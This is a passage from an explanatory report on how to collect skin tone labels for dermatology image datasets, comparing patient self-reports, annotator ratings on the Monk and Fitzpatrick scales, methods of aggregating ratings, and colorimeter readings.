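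Unless the form names a body site, patients will choose one. In the Tucson study, the median choice was the second-lightest shade for the inner arm and the fourth-lightest for the forearm. The same people gave both answers, so a clinic that asked about the inner arm would appear to have lighter-skinned patients than one that asked about the forearm.

The right site depends on what the label is for. The woman with the mole on her forearm can match her inner arm to the chart to describe her baseline color, or match the skin beside the mole to describe the skin color the image classifier will process. A dataset can hold both answers if it keeps them in separate columns.

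Patients need a mirror to rate their own face. Cu and colleagues gave patients neither a mirror nor a photograph, while the annotators looked at pictures of the forehead and cheeks. The patients and annotators often disagreed, which may be partly because they were judging different skin.

Gordon, Branigan and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Measuring Skin Color in Surveys*, compared 102 college students' ratings of their own skin with ratings by two interviewers. On a ten-shade chart, the interviewers' ratings correlated at −0.84 and −0.87 with the lightness of the cheek as measured by an instrument, and the students' own ratings correlated at −0.76. The values are negative because higher numbers on the chart mean darker skin. The interviewers could see each student's cheek directly and had practice from rating one student after another, and either advantage could explain why their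 ratings matched the instrument more closely.

Gordon and colleagues also controlled the lighting unusually carefully. They used an interior room with gray walls and furniture, covered participants' clothes in gray, and installed four lamps that imitated midday daylight. Few clinics can do this, but most can use the same room and lamps for every patient. If patients in one room consistently choose darker shades than similar patients in another, the lamps are a likely cause.

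A printed card has an advantage over a screen here because the same light falls on the card and the skin. A phone screen produces its own light, so its shades change with the brightness setting. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* that a color's appearance depends on the colors around it, so a clinic should keep to one version of the card.

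### The option to decline

Some patients will not want to answer. Martin and colleagues let participants refuse any question, and one of Gordon's students refused an instrument reading after learning that the device would flash. If a form has no way to decline, some reluctant patients will pick a shade at random or to please the staff, and no one will be able to tell their answers from the others.

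Refusals instead leave gaps, which can distort a count. Suppose a clinic photographs 100 patients with light skin and 100 with dark skin, and 10 of the first group and 40 of the second decline to give a shade. Only 40% of the labeled images will then show dark skin, although half of the patients have it. Cu and colleagues had to exclude 40 of their 130 patients for lack of a Monk score. A missing score can mean that the patient declined, was too ill to answer or was never asked. These explanations have different consequences, so the dataset should have a separate code for each, and another for patients who found no shade that fit.

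### Self-reported Fitzpatrick type as a guide to skin color

Many datasets use a patient's own Fitzpatrick type as a skin tone label, although the type is meant to describe how skin reacts to the sun. Sommers and colleagues tested how well this works. They enrolled 466 women and had complete data for 446, whose skin they measured on the inner upper arm, where tanning has the least effect. The table shows the average lightness (L*) for each type and the standard deviation, which measures how much women of that type varied.

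| Type chosen | Women | Average L* | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 | 68.0 | 2.5 |
| II | 54 | 65.1 | 6.0 |
| III | 143 | 60.3 | 8.5 |
| IV | 54 | 57.3 | 10.1 |
| V | 36 | 51.1 | 8.6 |
| VI | 138 | 42.8 | 5.8 |

Average lightness (L*) falls steadily as type increases, and the correlation between type and lightness across the whole sample was −0.77. But the types overlap heavily. The range within one standard deviation of the type IV average, an L* of 47 to 67, includes the averages for types II, III and V.

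The correlation was much weaker within racial groups, at −0.48 for white women, −0.52 for women of other identities and −0.23 for Black women. Among Black women, the chosen type accounted for only about 5% of the variation in lightness (the square of −0.23). Like the ICC, correlations tend to shrink when people in a group are similar, so part of this drop is expected. But 71% of the Black women chose type VI, and the label cannot distinguish the lighter women among them from the darker ones.

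*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in 345 people at a face recognition laboratory in Maryland. Participants chose their skin type from six descriptions on a paper form, and the researchers measured the lightness of the skin over their cheekbones. The chosen type alone explained 48% of the variation in lightness, race alone 72%, and the two together 77%. Within each racial group, the rank correlation between type and lightness fell from 0.51 to 0.23.

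Race predicted skin color so well partly because the sample had 181 Black and 164 white people, two groups whose lightness readings hardly overlapped. It would probably do less well in a clinic with many Latino and Asian patients. The cheek readings also included any tan or makeup, which may have weakened the link with Fitzpatrick type. Even so, predicting skin color less accurately than a two-way division by race is a poor result for a six-step scale. Howard and colleagues advise against using Fitzpatrick type at all to evaluate systems that analyze images.

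A smaller study, *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* (Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues, 2026), appears to contradict them. It compared the self-reported Fitzpatrick types of 52 people in Canada with colorimeter readings from their foreheads and found a correlation of −0.88 with the individual typology angle (ITA). But the researchers made a special effort to recruit people with very light and very dark skin. In such a sample, the correlation will be strong as long as these two groups choose different types, even if the types do not separate people with similar skin. Self-reported type can therefore show whether a dataset includes both light and dark skin, but it is too coarse to compare brown skin with very dark skin.

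Patients and clinicians often agree on the patient's Fitzpatrick skin type. *Fitzpatrick Skin Type Self Reporting Versus Provider Reporting* (Bhanot, Bassue and colleagues, 2024) compared patients' reports with clinicians' at a dermatology practice. The reports matched for 84% of 472 patients, and most mismatches were between neighboring types, according to Practical Dermatology's *Study Highlights Gaps in Fitzpatrick Skin Type Determination* (2024). This supports patients' ability to report how their skin reacts to the sun, but it is not evidence that the type describes their skin color, because both patients and clinicians were judging sun reaction.

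### Why questions about burning and tanning fit dark skin poorly

Part of the problem is that people understand the word "tan" differently. Sommers and colleagues review a study in which 270 white, Hispanic, Asian and Black people answered questions about burning and tanning. The answers of 114 participants (42%) did not fit any Fitzpatrick type. Some Black participants said they did not tan but that their skin got darker. Someone who uses "tan" only for pale skin turning brown can truthfully answer "never tans", but on the Fitzpatrick scale that answer belongs to type I, the palest.

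In the same study, instrument readings of melanin differed clearly between types IV and V when dermatologists assigned the types, but did not differ when participants chose their own. The researchers suggested asking instead whether the skin becomes irritated, tender, itchy or darker. Bhanot and colleagues included such words in their questionnaire, which may have contributed to the high agreement they found.

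Sunburn raises a similar difficulty. People usually recognize it by redness, which is harder to see on dark skin, so a dark-skinned person may feel pain and itching after a day outdoors without calling it a burn. Sommers and colleagues also cite a South African survey in which 95.6% of 390 Black participants described themselves as sensitive to the sun. The type VI description, "never burns", does not fit such people well, but the options that mention burning often include words like "fair" or "olive".

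Many people reject all six descriptions when the form allows it. In a study of 2,085 Black adults in California, also cited by Sommers and colleagues, 59% chose "none of the above describes me". Without that option, they would have had to choose a type that they did not think described them, and a clinic would have no way to tell which labels were forced.

Despite these problems, clinics still use Fitzpatrick type for skin color, partly because no alternative is universally accepted, according to an article on MDedge, a medical news site. Sommers and colleagues recommend asking about color and sun reaction separately. This would also suit a dataset, because an auditor could choose the relevant column.

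### The Rotterdam comparison

The most direct test of whether patients can use the Monk scale comes from two hospitals in Rotterdam. *Raising the standard for skin tone labels*, a research poster by Diamantidis, Ingvar and colleagues, presents results from 517 adults at dermatology outpatient clinics. The team made a special effort to reach usually underrepresented communities, and the participants were born in 44 countries.

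One of three trained investigators rated each participant on both the Fitzpatrick and the Monk scale. The participants, who had no training, then rated themselves on both scales without knowing the investigator's answers. As a reference, the team calculated the ITA from spectrophotometer readings of the back of the forearm, which record how much light the skin reflects at each wavelength.

Weighted kappa between patients' and investigators' labels was 0.91 on the Monk scale and 0.76 on the Fitzpatrick scale. Both values use quadratic weights, so small disagreements hardly lower the score if the sample covers a wide range of skin tones.

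A rough calculation shows how much this matters. On the Monk scale, 54% of the participants were in shades 1 to 4, 33% in shades 5 to 7 and 13% in shades 8 to 10. Assuming an even spread within each group, the squared difference between the shades of two randomly chosen participants averages about 13. If every patient chose a shade exactly one step away from the investigator's, the average squared difference would be 1, and kappa would be 1 − 1/13, or 0.92. So a kappa of 0.91 is possible even if no patient chooses the same shade as the investigator. With linear weights, the same answers would give a kappa of about 0.65.

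The number of steps also affects the comparison between the scales. The same calculation for the Fitzpatrick scale gives an average squared difference of about 5, so if every patient were one type off, kappa would be 0.80. Some of the Monk scale's advantage may therefore come from having more and smaller steps, and patients may not have matched the investigators exactly any more often with it. Other evidence does favor the Monk scale, however. Disagreements of three steps or more were more common on the Fitzpatrick scale, where three steps is half the scale. Monk ratings also followed the instrument readings more closely than Fitzpatrick ratings, especially when patients rated themselves.

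Disagreement was concentrated at the extremes of both scales. This is a serious drawback for fairness audits, which often focus most on the darkest skin. Only about 67 participants were in shades 8 to 10, so the high overall kappa mostly reflects people with lighter skin.

The investigators also met the patients in person, which favored agreement because both could look at the same skin in the same light. Annotators who work from photographs do not have that advantage, so the result does not show how well they would agree with patients.

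Neither scale separated people well by pigment. The ITA had an average standard deviation of 11.8 degrees within a Monk shade, compared with 13.7 degrees within a Fitzpatrick type. That is a small improvement, given that the Monk scale has ten steps and the Fitzpatrick scale has six. If the readings within a Monk shade follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie in a band nearly 24 degrees wide, while the whole "intermediate" class of the ITA covers 13 degrees.

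Merging the shades into the three groups used in the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on pulse oximeters (1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10) did not remove the overlap. In Rotterdam, 67.1% of the middle group overlapped with the light group in measured pigment and 63.0% overlapped with the dark group, so at least 30% overlapped with both. An audit comparing these groups may miss a real difference because people with similar skin are in different groups. Diamantidis and colleagues consider self-reported Monk ratings a practical way to collect labels on a large scale, but prefer instrument readings where they are feasible.

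### Whether people see themselves on the scale

Patients may be more willing to answer if they can find themselves on the chart, and a poor chart is most likely to deter women, people of color and people with darker skin. The US survey of 2,214 people measured whether respondents could find themselves on the scales. *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive* (Monk and Eyee, 2024) reports that the preference for the Monk scale over the Fitzpatrick scale was especially strong among these groups.

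People who feel represented by a skin tone scale may still pick a shade next to their closest match. In Google's *A closer look at the research*, the social psychologist Courtney Heldreth, who worked on the survey, explains that the team was looking for the moment when people can see their skin tone on the scale. The survey did not test whether people then chose the shade closest to their measured color.

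Adding more shades is unlikely to solve this. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues also used a guide with 138 color swatches, and both participants and staff had trouble choosing because many looked the same. Respondents to the survey felt that ten shades were as inclusive as 40, so a clinic can use a short chart without making more patients feel left out. The respondents all lived in the United States, so a clinic elsewhere should try the chart with its own patients first.

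### New images and old archives

For new images, patients can supply a skin tone label at almost no cost, and only they can report how their skin reacts to the sun. Asking them also respects their right to describe themselves. Asking is most useful when staff take the photograph, because the patient can then hold a skin tone chart against the skin being photographed. The answers are good enough to show roughly which skin tones a dataset covers, but less suitable for comparing neighboring shades or clinics that followed different procedures.

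Self-reported labels are harder to collect for old archives. Even if a hospital can trace its former patients, their forearms may be more or less tanned now than on the day of the photograph. Their skin's reaction to sun and the color of their inner arm should change less, so late answers about those are easier to defend. Staff could show patients their old photographs, but the patients would then be judging an image, with the same uncertainty about lighting as any annotator. The people who reply may also differ from those who have moved, died or lost trust in the hospital. Most archives therefore have to rely on perceived labels and colors calculated from the images.

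## Collecting labels from annotators

Labeling an archive by eye involves choosing and training annotators, deciding what to show them, picking a scale, and deciding how many ratings to collect and how to combine them. Papers often do not report these choices. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labeled skin tone. Only nine described their procedure in detail, analyzed annotators' uncertainty or disagreement, and gave the distribution of skin tones. Of the other 41, ten did not describe the procedure, eight did not name the scale, and seven were unclear about who the annotators were.

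### Dermatologists, photographers or lay workers

A dermatologist seems the obvious annotator for pictures of skin disease, and some teams rely on just one. Stothers et al. (2025), in *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation*, had one dermatologist assign a Fitzpatrick type to each of 754 images, of which 16 were type VI.

Two dermatologists might well assign different skin types to the same photograph. In *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2022) asked three dermatologists to assign Fitzpatrick types by eye to 460 photographs of skin conditions, 320 from textbooks and 140 from online atlases. Workers at two labeling companies, Scale AI and Centaur Labs, labeled the same images, and an algorithm estimated the types from the pixels. The table shows how well each method matched the individual dermatologists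 on the textbook images.

| Compared with a dermatologist | Same type | Within one type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dermatologist | 50–55% | 92–94% | 0.84–0.86 |
| Scale AI workers, combined | 48–58% | 91–94% | 0.86–0.88 |
| Centaur Labs workers, combined | 38–43% | 79–88% | 0.83–0.88 |
| Algorithm | 27–40% | 69–76% | 0.52–0.57 |

Two dermatologists chose the same skin type for only about half of the images, although they seldom differed by more than one type. Differences of one type still matter at the dark end of the scale, where one dermatologist put 13 images in type VI and another put 30, with 12 in common. The choice of dermatologist could therefore more than double the number of type VI images in an audit.

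The combined crowd labels correlated with each dermatologist's labels about as well as the dermatologists' labels did with one another. But this compares many workers with one doctor, since Scale AI supplied at least 378 ratings per textbook image. When Groh and colleagues drew smaller random samples of those ratings, the average of three workers' ratings correlated at 0.74 with the first dermatologist's labels, the average of 12 at 0.84, and the average of 24 at 0.86. The second dermatologist's labels correlated at 0.84 with the first's, so by this measure it takes about a dozen unscreened workers to match one dermatologist.

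Crowds are less dependable on difficult images. The 140 atlas images came from Fitzpatrick17k, which has 16,577 photographs. Groh and colleagues chose half of the 140 because the two crowds had differed on them by more than one type. On these, the correlations between dermatologists fell to between 0.59 and 0.66, and those between crowds and dermatologists ranged from 0.32 to 0.63. The algorithm's correlations were close to zero. Crowds may do worse because some diseases discolor the skin, which a dermatologist can recognize and allow for. Groh and colleagues recommend that experts review images on which the crowds disagree this much. Fitzpatrick17k has 1,365 of them, about 9% of the images to which both crowds gave a type.

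Dermatologists may also judge a different skin color from the one the dataset maker wants labeled. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, interviewed several kinds of experts in a pilot study. Dermatologists were more likely to try to work out the color of the skin under a person's clothes, while photographers judged the skin they could see and corrected for the lighting. The team chose photographers because it wanted labels that reflect how people see one another. A dataset maker who wants the baseline color might prefer the dermatologists' approach. The instructions should state which skin to judge.

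### Training with example images

Schumann and colleagues also released MST-E, a set of example images for training annotators on the Monk scale. It has 1,515 photographs and 31 videos of 19 people who together cover all ten shades. The people appear in different poses and lighting, and some wear masks. Ellis Monk picked the most representative photograph of each person and approved its shade. Annotators can learn to allow for lighting by seeing the same person, with the same label, in bright and dim light. The license allows using the images to train annotators and test models, but not to train models.

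The team then had trained workers in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana label the set, with five ratings per image from each country. The median of the combined ratings was within one shade of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people. It was 0.78 shades away on average in both good and poor lighting, so the workers seem to have allowed for the lighting. But since nearly every median was within one shade, that average also means that most of them differed from Monk's label by a shade. Monk's labels are also judgments by eye, so the result shows that trained workers use the scale roughly as its designer does, which is weaker evidence than a match with measured skin color.

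In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) gave annotators more detailed instructions. Their dataset has 42,313 face images of 3,564 people. Annotators saw Monk reference images, including examples in poor light, on the screen beside each person. They also followed a ten-page protocol that prohibited them from inferring skin tone from race or lighting. One annotator labeled everyone, and two more labeled 1,000 of the people, 100 from each shade, as a check. On average, pairs of annotators chose the same shade for 38.8% of these people and were within one shade for 88%.

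The study had no group working without the protocol, so it cannot show how much the protocol helped. A written rule can stop annotators from consciously reasoning that a Black man's skin must be darker than it looks, but it may do little to reduce the effects of names and neighboring faces, which do not depend on deliberate reasoning. The labels for the other 2,564 people also rest on one annotator's judgment.

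A test can screen out careless workers. At Centaur Labs, workers had to match reference labels on at least 40% of 25 images before their ratings counted, and then stay above 40% on their latest 50. Random guessing among six skin types would give about 17%. The threshold has to be fairly low because dermatologists match one another only half the time. A stricter test would select people who see skin the way the reference labelers do, so their agreement would partly result from the selection.

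Reference labels can also be wrong, so workers need a way to dispute them. For 12 of the textbook images, Centaur Labs workers reported that the first dermatologist's label was incorrect. In five of these, the second dermatologist and both crowds agreed that the label was off by one type. In six others, the second dermatologist agreed with the first, but both crowds disagreed.

### A whole face or a patch of skin

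Barrett and colleagues ran an experiment on how the display affects annotators. They recruited 165 people in the United States and gave each six images, either portraits or photographs of skin conditions. Participants saw Fitzpatrick or Monk swatches along a slider, in either light-to-dark or dark-to-light order. They marked a lower and an upper limit rather than a single shade, so the width of the range showed how unsure they were.

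Participants agreed more about skin tone in portraits than in images of skin conditions, and image type was the only factor that significantly affected agreement. The lack of faces in the skin condition images may not be the cause, because the two sets also showed different people and only one showed diseased skin. Faces could also raise agreement without making the labels more accurate, if annotators share assumptions about which skin tone goes with which race.

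A second study shows how hard it is to tell useful context from a racial cue. In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments*, Krishnapriya, Pangelinan and colleagues had six people rate 1,871 police photographs of African American men on a six-step scale from light to dark. The raters saw the whole photograph, while a program used only the pixels of facial skin. The raters' labels averaged 5.2 and the program's 4.2. Part of the gap may come from where the program draws the boundaries between steps. The raters may have ignored the glare on foreheads and cheeks and looked at the shaded jaw and neck instead, which would make their labels better. They may also have chosen darker labels because they noticed that all the men were Black. The researchers plan to show raters only a segment of skin, but this would remove the clues to the lighting along with the clues to race.

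Schumann and colleagues kept the context by showing workers both a close-up of the person and the full photograph, with a box around the person. The workers recorded which part of the body they had judged. They could mark an image as difficult, or skip it if no skin was visible. For a lesion archive, a reasonable compromise is to show the widest available photograph with the face covered and the patient's name and race hidden. This keeps some clues to the lighting while removing many clues to the patient's race.

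The order of the images matters too, because a run of pale faces makes the next one look darker. Shuffling the images separately for each annotator prevents the same preceding images from affecting every rating of an image. Annotators also deserve a clear warning about what they will see. Some of Barrett's participants found the pictures of skin disease unsettling even though the recruitment notice, the instructions and the consent form had all mentioned them.

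### The scale and its order

More shades allow finer labels, but Weir and colleagues caution in their survey of skin tone assessment that scales with many levels may be harder to apply reliably. In their later study at a New York cancer center, two raters who judged patients in person agreed more closely on the ten-shade Monk scale than on the Pantone SkinTone Guide, which has 15 levels of pigment and a separate rating for undertone. Linearly weighted kappa was 0.75 on the Monk scale, while kappa on the Pantone guide was 0.45 for pigment and 0.37 for undertone.

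Using fewer categories makes agreement easier but can remove a distinction that an audit needs. For *Fairness is in the details* (2025), an audit of face datasets, three lay annotators assigned Fitzpatrick types and rarely all agreed on types III and IV, so the researchers merged the two. Some audits, including Tjiu and Lu's pooled comparison, count type III as light skin and type IV as dark. Annotators can use the full scale even if the auditor expects to merge groups, because merging later is easy but splitting a merged group requires new ratings.

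In Barrett's experiment, participants generally marked narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light. This indicated more certainty in their own answers, but they did not agree with one another more closely. The slider required the lower limit first, so reversing the scale also changed whether people chose the light or dark end of their range first. The finding may not apply to the usual task of clicking one swatch, but it gives dataset makers a reason to keep one order throughout a project and document it.

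Neither the choice of scale nor the participants' own skin tone clearly affected agreement or bias. However, the test of participants' skin tone was weak because 78% of them were white and few had dark skin.

### The number of ratings

Many projects collect three ratings per image. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten when image quality is poor or unknown, with at least two from each of five world regions. For well-lit images, they consider one rating from each region enough.

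The benefit of extra ratings depends on how reliable a single one is. If *r* is the intraclass correlation (ICC) for one rating, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of *k* ratings:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the study by Cu and colleagues, the ICC for a single annotator was about 0.39, and at that level ten ratings would give a reliability of 0.86. If a single rating has an ICC of 0.90, three ratings give 0.96 and ten give 0.99, so the last seven are hardly worth paying for. A pilot with a few hundred images can show which case applies.

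Crowd ratings for a small dataset have a modest cost. Schumann and colleagues spent about $780,000 on ratings for the 1,515 MST-E photographs and 86,809 faces from a public image collection. Estimated wages ranged from $6 an hour in India to $19 in Hungary. If each photograph and face received the planned 25 ratings, each rating cost about 35 cents. At that price, ten ratings for each of 2,000 images would cost $7,000.

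Another option is to collect more ratings only where annotators disagree. Centaur Labs stopped collecting ratings for an image once one answer had three more votes than any other. If that hadn't happened after 20 ratings, it used the most common answer. Under this rule, an easy image may need only three ratings, while a difficult one gets up to 20. Later users can treat a high number of ratings as a warning that the image was difficult to label.

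### The median, the majority and the full distribution

Suppose five annotators rate one photograph on the Monk scale and choose shades 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The table shows the label each method would give and the group the image would fall into under the FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters (1 to 4, 5 to 7 or 8 to 10).

| Method | Label | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (at least three votes) | None | None |
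| Most common shade | 4 | Light |
| Median | 5 | Medium |
| Mean | 5.2, rounded to 5 | Medium |
| Full distribution | 40% shade 4, 20% each for 5, 6 and 7 | 40% light, 60% medium |

Using the most common shade puts the image in the light group, although three of the five annotators chose a medium shade. This happens because counting votes ignores the order of the shades, so 5 and 6 count as being as different as 1 and 10. The median uses the order and places the image in the medium group, which most of the annotators chose.

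The median is also less affected by misclicks. If the annotator who chose 7 had clicked 10 by accident, the mean would rise from 5.2 to 5.8 and round to 6, but the median would still be 5. Krishnapriya and colleagues compared the rounded mean with the most common rating and found similar results. They chose the mean to limit the effect of misclicks, but the median does this better. With an even number of ratings, the median can fall between two shades, so the project needs a rounding rule before it starts.

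With the full distribution instead of a single label, an auditor could count 0.4 of this image toward the light group and 0.6 toward the medium group, or check whether the result changes when images with widely spread ratings are left out. But the distribution does not show why the annotators disagreed. The image may be badly lit, or two annotators may habitually choose light shades. To distinguish these causes, the dataset maker needs to keep every rating with an anonymous code for the annotator.

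In Fitzpatrick17k, the number of images in a skin type can depend heavily on which company labeled them. Scale AI based most of its labels on about four ratings each, far fewer than in the textbook test, while Centaur Labs typically collected between 9 and 20 per image. For the 15,230 images that both companies assigned a Fitzpatrick type, their labels match 48% of the time and are within one type 91% of the time. Yet Centaur Labs put 5,561 images in type I, the lightest, almost twice as many as the 2,947 Scale AI put there.

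One remedy is to run the analysis with both sets of labels. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues did this in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026), using a part of Fitzpatrick17k in which annotators had also recorded clinical signs. Among images of the same disease, the odds of a "redness" label on dark skin were 0.17 times those on light skin with Scale AI's skin types and 0.14 times with Centaur Labs's. For excess pigment, the ratios were 6.2 and 9.9. The direction of each difference was therefore the same with either set, but the size of the second depended on which was used. Li and colleagues also note that the dataset has many near-duplicate images and inconsistent skin type labels. They removed duplicates using an earlier audit, which left 11,394 images.

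### Why some studies find near-perfect agreement

The task looks much easier in other studies. In *Measuring Skin Color*, Gordon, Branigan and colleagues had 46 students, five staff members and 459 online participants rate stock photographs of 40 people. The ICC for a single rating was between 0.83 and 0.91, depending on the group of raters and the scale. In *Predictors of Biracial adolescent racial self‐categorization when confronted with monoracist demographic forms*, at least three research assistants rated each student's yearbook photograph, and the ICC was 0.98.

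Much of the difference comes from the choice of statistic and the range of people in the sample. The annotators in *Skin Tone in the Wild* chose the same shade only 38.8% of the time, but their ICC was 0.939. Both results are possible because the check used 100 people from each of the ten shades, which gives a variance of 8.25. If every disagreement larger than one shade was exactly two shades, the squared difference between two annotators averages 0.97, so each annotator's error variance is about 0.49. The ICC is then roughly 1 − 0.49/8.25, or 0.94. In a clinic where most patients have similar skin tones and the variance is 2, the same disagreements would give an ICC of about 0.76.

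Gordon and colleagues also chose photographs covering a wide range of skin tones. Agreement was lower for photographs of white people, whose skin tones varied least. By contrast, Krishnapriya and colleagues studied only African American men, most of whom received similar labels. Their images were color-corrected and their six raters had example faces to consult, but all six chose the same step for just 2.5% of the images and were within one step of one another for 51.6%.

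Those figures are far lower than the dermatologists' 50% to 55%, but they measure agreement among six people instead of two. If each rater independently picked an image's most common step 54% of the time, all six would do so for about 2.5% of images. To compare studies, a reader needs the share of annotator pairs that match exactly, the share that are within one step of each other, and the distribution of shades in the sample.

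Working conditions explain some of the remaining difference. Gordon's raters saw the swatches below each photograph. The yearbook raters saw the scale and the photograph side by side on one screen, so a dim monitor affected both. The General Social Survey interviewers worked from memory and met people in different places, two years apart. A visible palette should reduce memory errors, but in the experiment by Abrajano and colleagues it did not weaken the effect of preceding faces.

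### Which errors averaging removes

Averaging ratings works best for reducing errors that differ from one rating to the next, such as slips and moments of inattention. Their effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so quadrupling the ratings halves it.

Some annotators also consistently rate skin as lighter or darker than others do. Cu and colleagues had three annotators rate each facial region three times. The annotators were consistent with themselves but often disagreed with one another, which suggests that each drew the boundaries between shades differently. Adding annotators helps with this in a way that repeat ratings from the same person do not, because one person's dark ratings can offset another's light ones. However, if the same three people label the whole dataset, their average tendency still affects every image.

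Averaging reduces random error but not errors that annotators share, such as the shift of 0.26 shades that Garcia and Abascal found with Hispanic names. Individual ratings of a typical face in that experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.35, so the average of ten would have a random error of about 0.43 shades. With 27 ratings, the random error would fall to 0.26, the same size as the effect of the name, and with more ratings the shared bias would be the larger error. In the study by Cook and colleagues, about 250 raters of varied backgrounds judged each image on each scale, and their ratings still showed a shared racial bias.

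A more diverse pool helps when groups of annotators err in different directions. In the experiment by Abrajano and colleagues, white and Black workers' ratings of Black faces differed by half a point, so the average from a pool with equal numbers of both would fall a quarter of a point from each group's average. This is an improvement only if the true skin tone lies near that midpoint. The label also depends on who is in the pool, since a pool that was 80% white would give Black faces a label 0.15 points darker than an evenly split one.

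The evidence for recruiting annotators from several regions is mixed. Schumann and colleagues compared ratings by photographers in India and the United States in 36 tests and found three significant differences, when chance would produce about two. Two of the three concerned the same person, whom the photographers in India tended to rate 3 to 5 and those in the United States 5 to 7. The larger crowd study found clear statistical differences between regions, but with so many ratings even small differences are detectable, and each region's median was on average less than one shade from Monk's label. Using several regions is a sensible precaution, though the number of ratings probably matters more.

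Schumann and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, hiring annotators from the region where the system will be used, because they may understand the local context better. Such annotators would suit a study of how local people perceive patients, but they may share a local prejudice that links skin tone with class. If a dataset is meant to describe the skin itself, that prejudice would bias the labels, and adding more local annotators would not remove the bias.

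Annotators can agree closely and still all be wrong. If a flash has washed out the skin and the crop shows nothing else, all ten annotators may choose a shade that is too light. To detect such an error, the dataset maker needs information from outside the annotator pool, such as the patient's self-reported skin tone or an instrument reading.

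## Measuring skin color with instruments and software

A colorimeter measures the color of a patch of skin on a particular day, and its reading does not depend on the patient's name, face or race. It cannot by itself settle disputes between patients and annotators, because people still have to decide which patch to measure and how dark skin must be to count as dark. Skin color is harder to measure in old photographs, because software has to calculate it from pixels and is often far less reliable than an instrument placed on the skin.

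### Taking a reading

Staff calibrate the device on a white plate, or on both a white and a black plate, then hold it upright against the skin. The device shines its own light through a small opening, which keeps out room light, and measures how much light the skin reflects at different wavelengths. It converts the result into CIELAB coordinates, and many models also calculate the individual typology angle (ITA).

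Pressing the device hard against the skin pushes blood out and changes the skin's color, so the guidelines that Vasudevan and colleagues review recommend light pressure. The guidelines also recommend taking three readings, lifting the device after each, in a room at 19 to 23 °C. The patch of skin measured should have no visible veins, moles, scars, tattoos or makeup. Calibration and a reading take a few seconds, but the devices are expensive. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues put the price of the SkinColorCatch, a colorimeter common in research, at about $8,500.

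In studies that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed, the angle correlated fairly closely with the amount of melanin in skin samples, at 0.87 to 0.93. But skin color also depends on blood flow, skin thickness, sun damage and other pigments, as Ly, Dyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Research Techniques Made Simple*. One of these pigments is bilirubin, which builds up in jaundice and makes skin yellower. This moves the angle toward zero even if the amount of melanin stays the same.

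Device settings affect some color values more than others. Gordon and colleagues measured students' cheeks with the same instrument, using a larger and a smaller opening. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two sets of measurements was 0.96 for lightness and 0.90 for yellowness, but only 0.65 for redness, which is not used to calculate the individual typology angle.

### Differences between devices, body sites and days

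A device can give consistent readings that are wrong. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues measured the foreheads of their 52 participants with the SkinColorCatch and with a cheaper device, the Nix Spectro 2. Repeated readings had an ICC of 0.99 on the SkinColorCatch and 0.97 on the Nix, but the Nix angles were on average 35.7 degrees lower than the SkinColorCatch angles. One person who reported Fitzpatrick type I, the palest, had a Nix angle of −32°, which falls in the "dark" class. Nine participants had angles below −50° on the Nix, compared with two on the SkinColorCatch.

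The problem may be specific to the Nix. *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts* (Lipnick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured 262 people in San Francisco with both the SkinColorCatch and a laboratory-grade spectrophotometer, and found that the distributions of angles from the two devices were indistinguishable. A clinic that buys a cheaper device can check it by also measuring a few dozen patients with another manufacturer's device.

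Even with a good device, readings vary by body site. Across their full study of 789 adults, Lipnick and colleagues found an average angle of 10.3° on the forehead and 27.4° on the inner upper arm, which gets less sun. The 17° difference is wider than the whole "intermediate" class.

Readings also change over time. Fifty-seven of the participants returned on other days, about 100 days apart on average. Three consecutive forehead readings differed by only about 1 degree, but each person's readings varied across visits by an average range of 11.9 degrees. Tanning, blood flow and small differences in where staff placed the device could all contribute. A reading taken months after a photograph may therefore indicate noticeably lighter or darker skin than the photograph shows.

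### The Memorial Sloan Kettering study

Weir and colleagues tested a colorimeter, three scales, photographs, crowd labels and pixel colors on 64 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. On each patient, they chose up to 13 lesions and 11 standard sites of normal skin, from the forehead to the sole of the foot, giving 1,329 sites in total. Two raters judged the sites in person on the Monk scale and the Pantone guide, in a room with standardized lighting. The team used the colorimeter, a SkinColorCatch, on only 47 of the patients because it was not available at the start, and they used it only on normal skin.

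| Comparison | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three colorimeter readings of the same site | ICC | 0.98 |
| Two raters in person, Monk scale | Weighted kappa | 0.75 |
| One rater in person and from cross-polarized photographs, Monk scale | Weighted kappa | 0.66 |
| One rater in person and from white-light photographs, Monk scale | Weighted kappa | 0.61 |
| Clinic and crowd, Fitzpatrick type | Weighted kappa | 0.66 |
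| Colorimeter and image pixels, ITA | ICC | 0.00–0.19 |

The ICC of 0.98 measures agreement between repeated readings from one colorimeter, while the kappa of 0.75 measures agreement between two different people, so the gap between them does not show how much better the colorimeter is than a person. Comparing two colorimeters would be fairer. The ICC also penalizes small disagreements less than linearly weighted kappa does.

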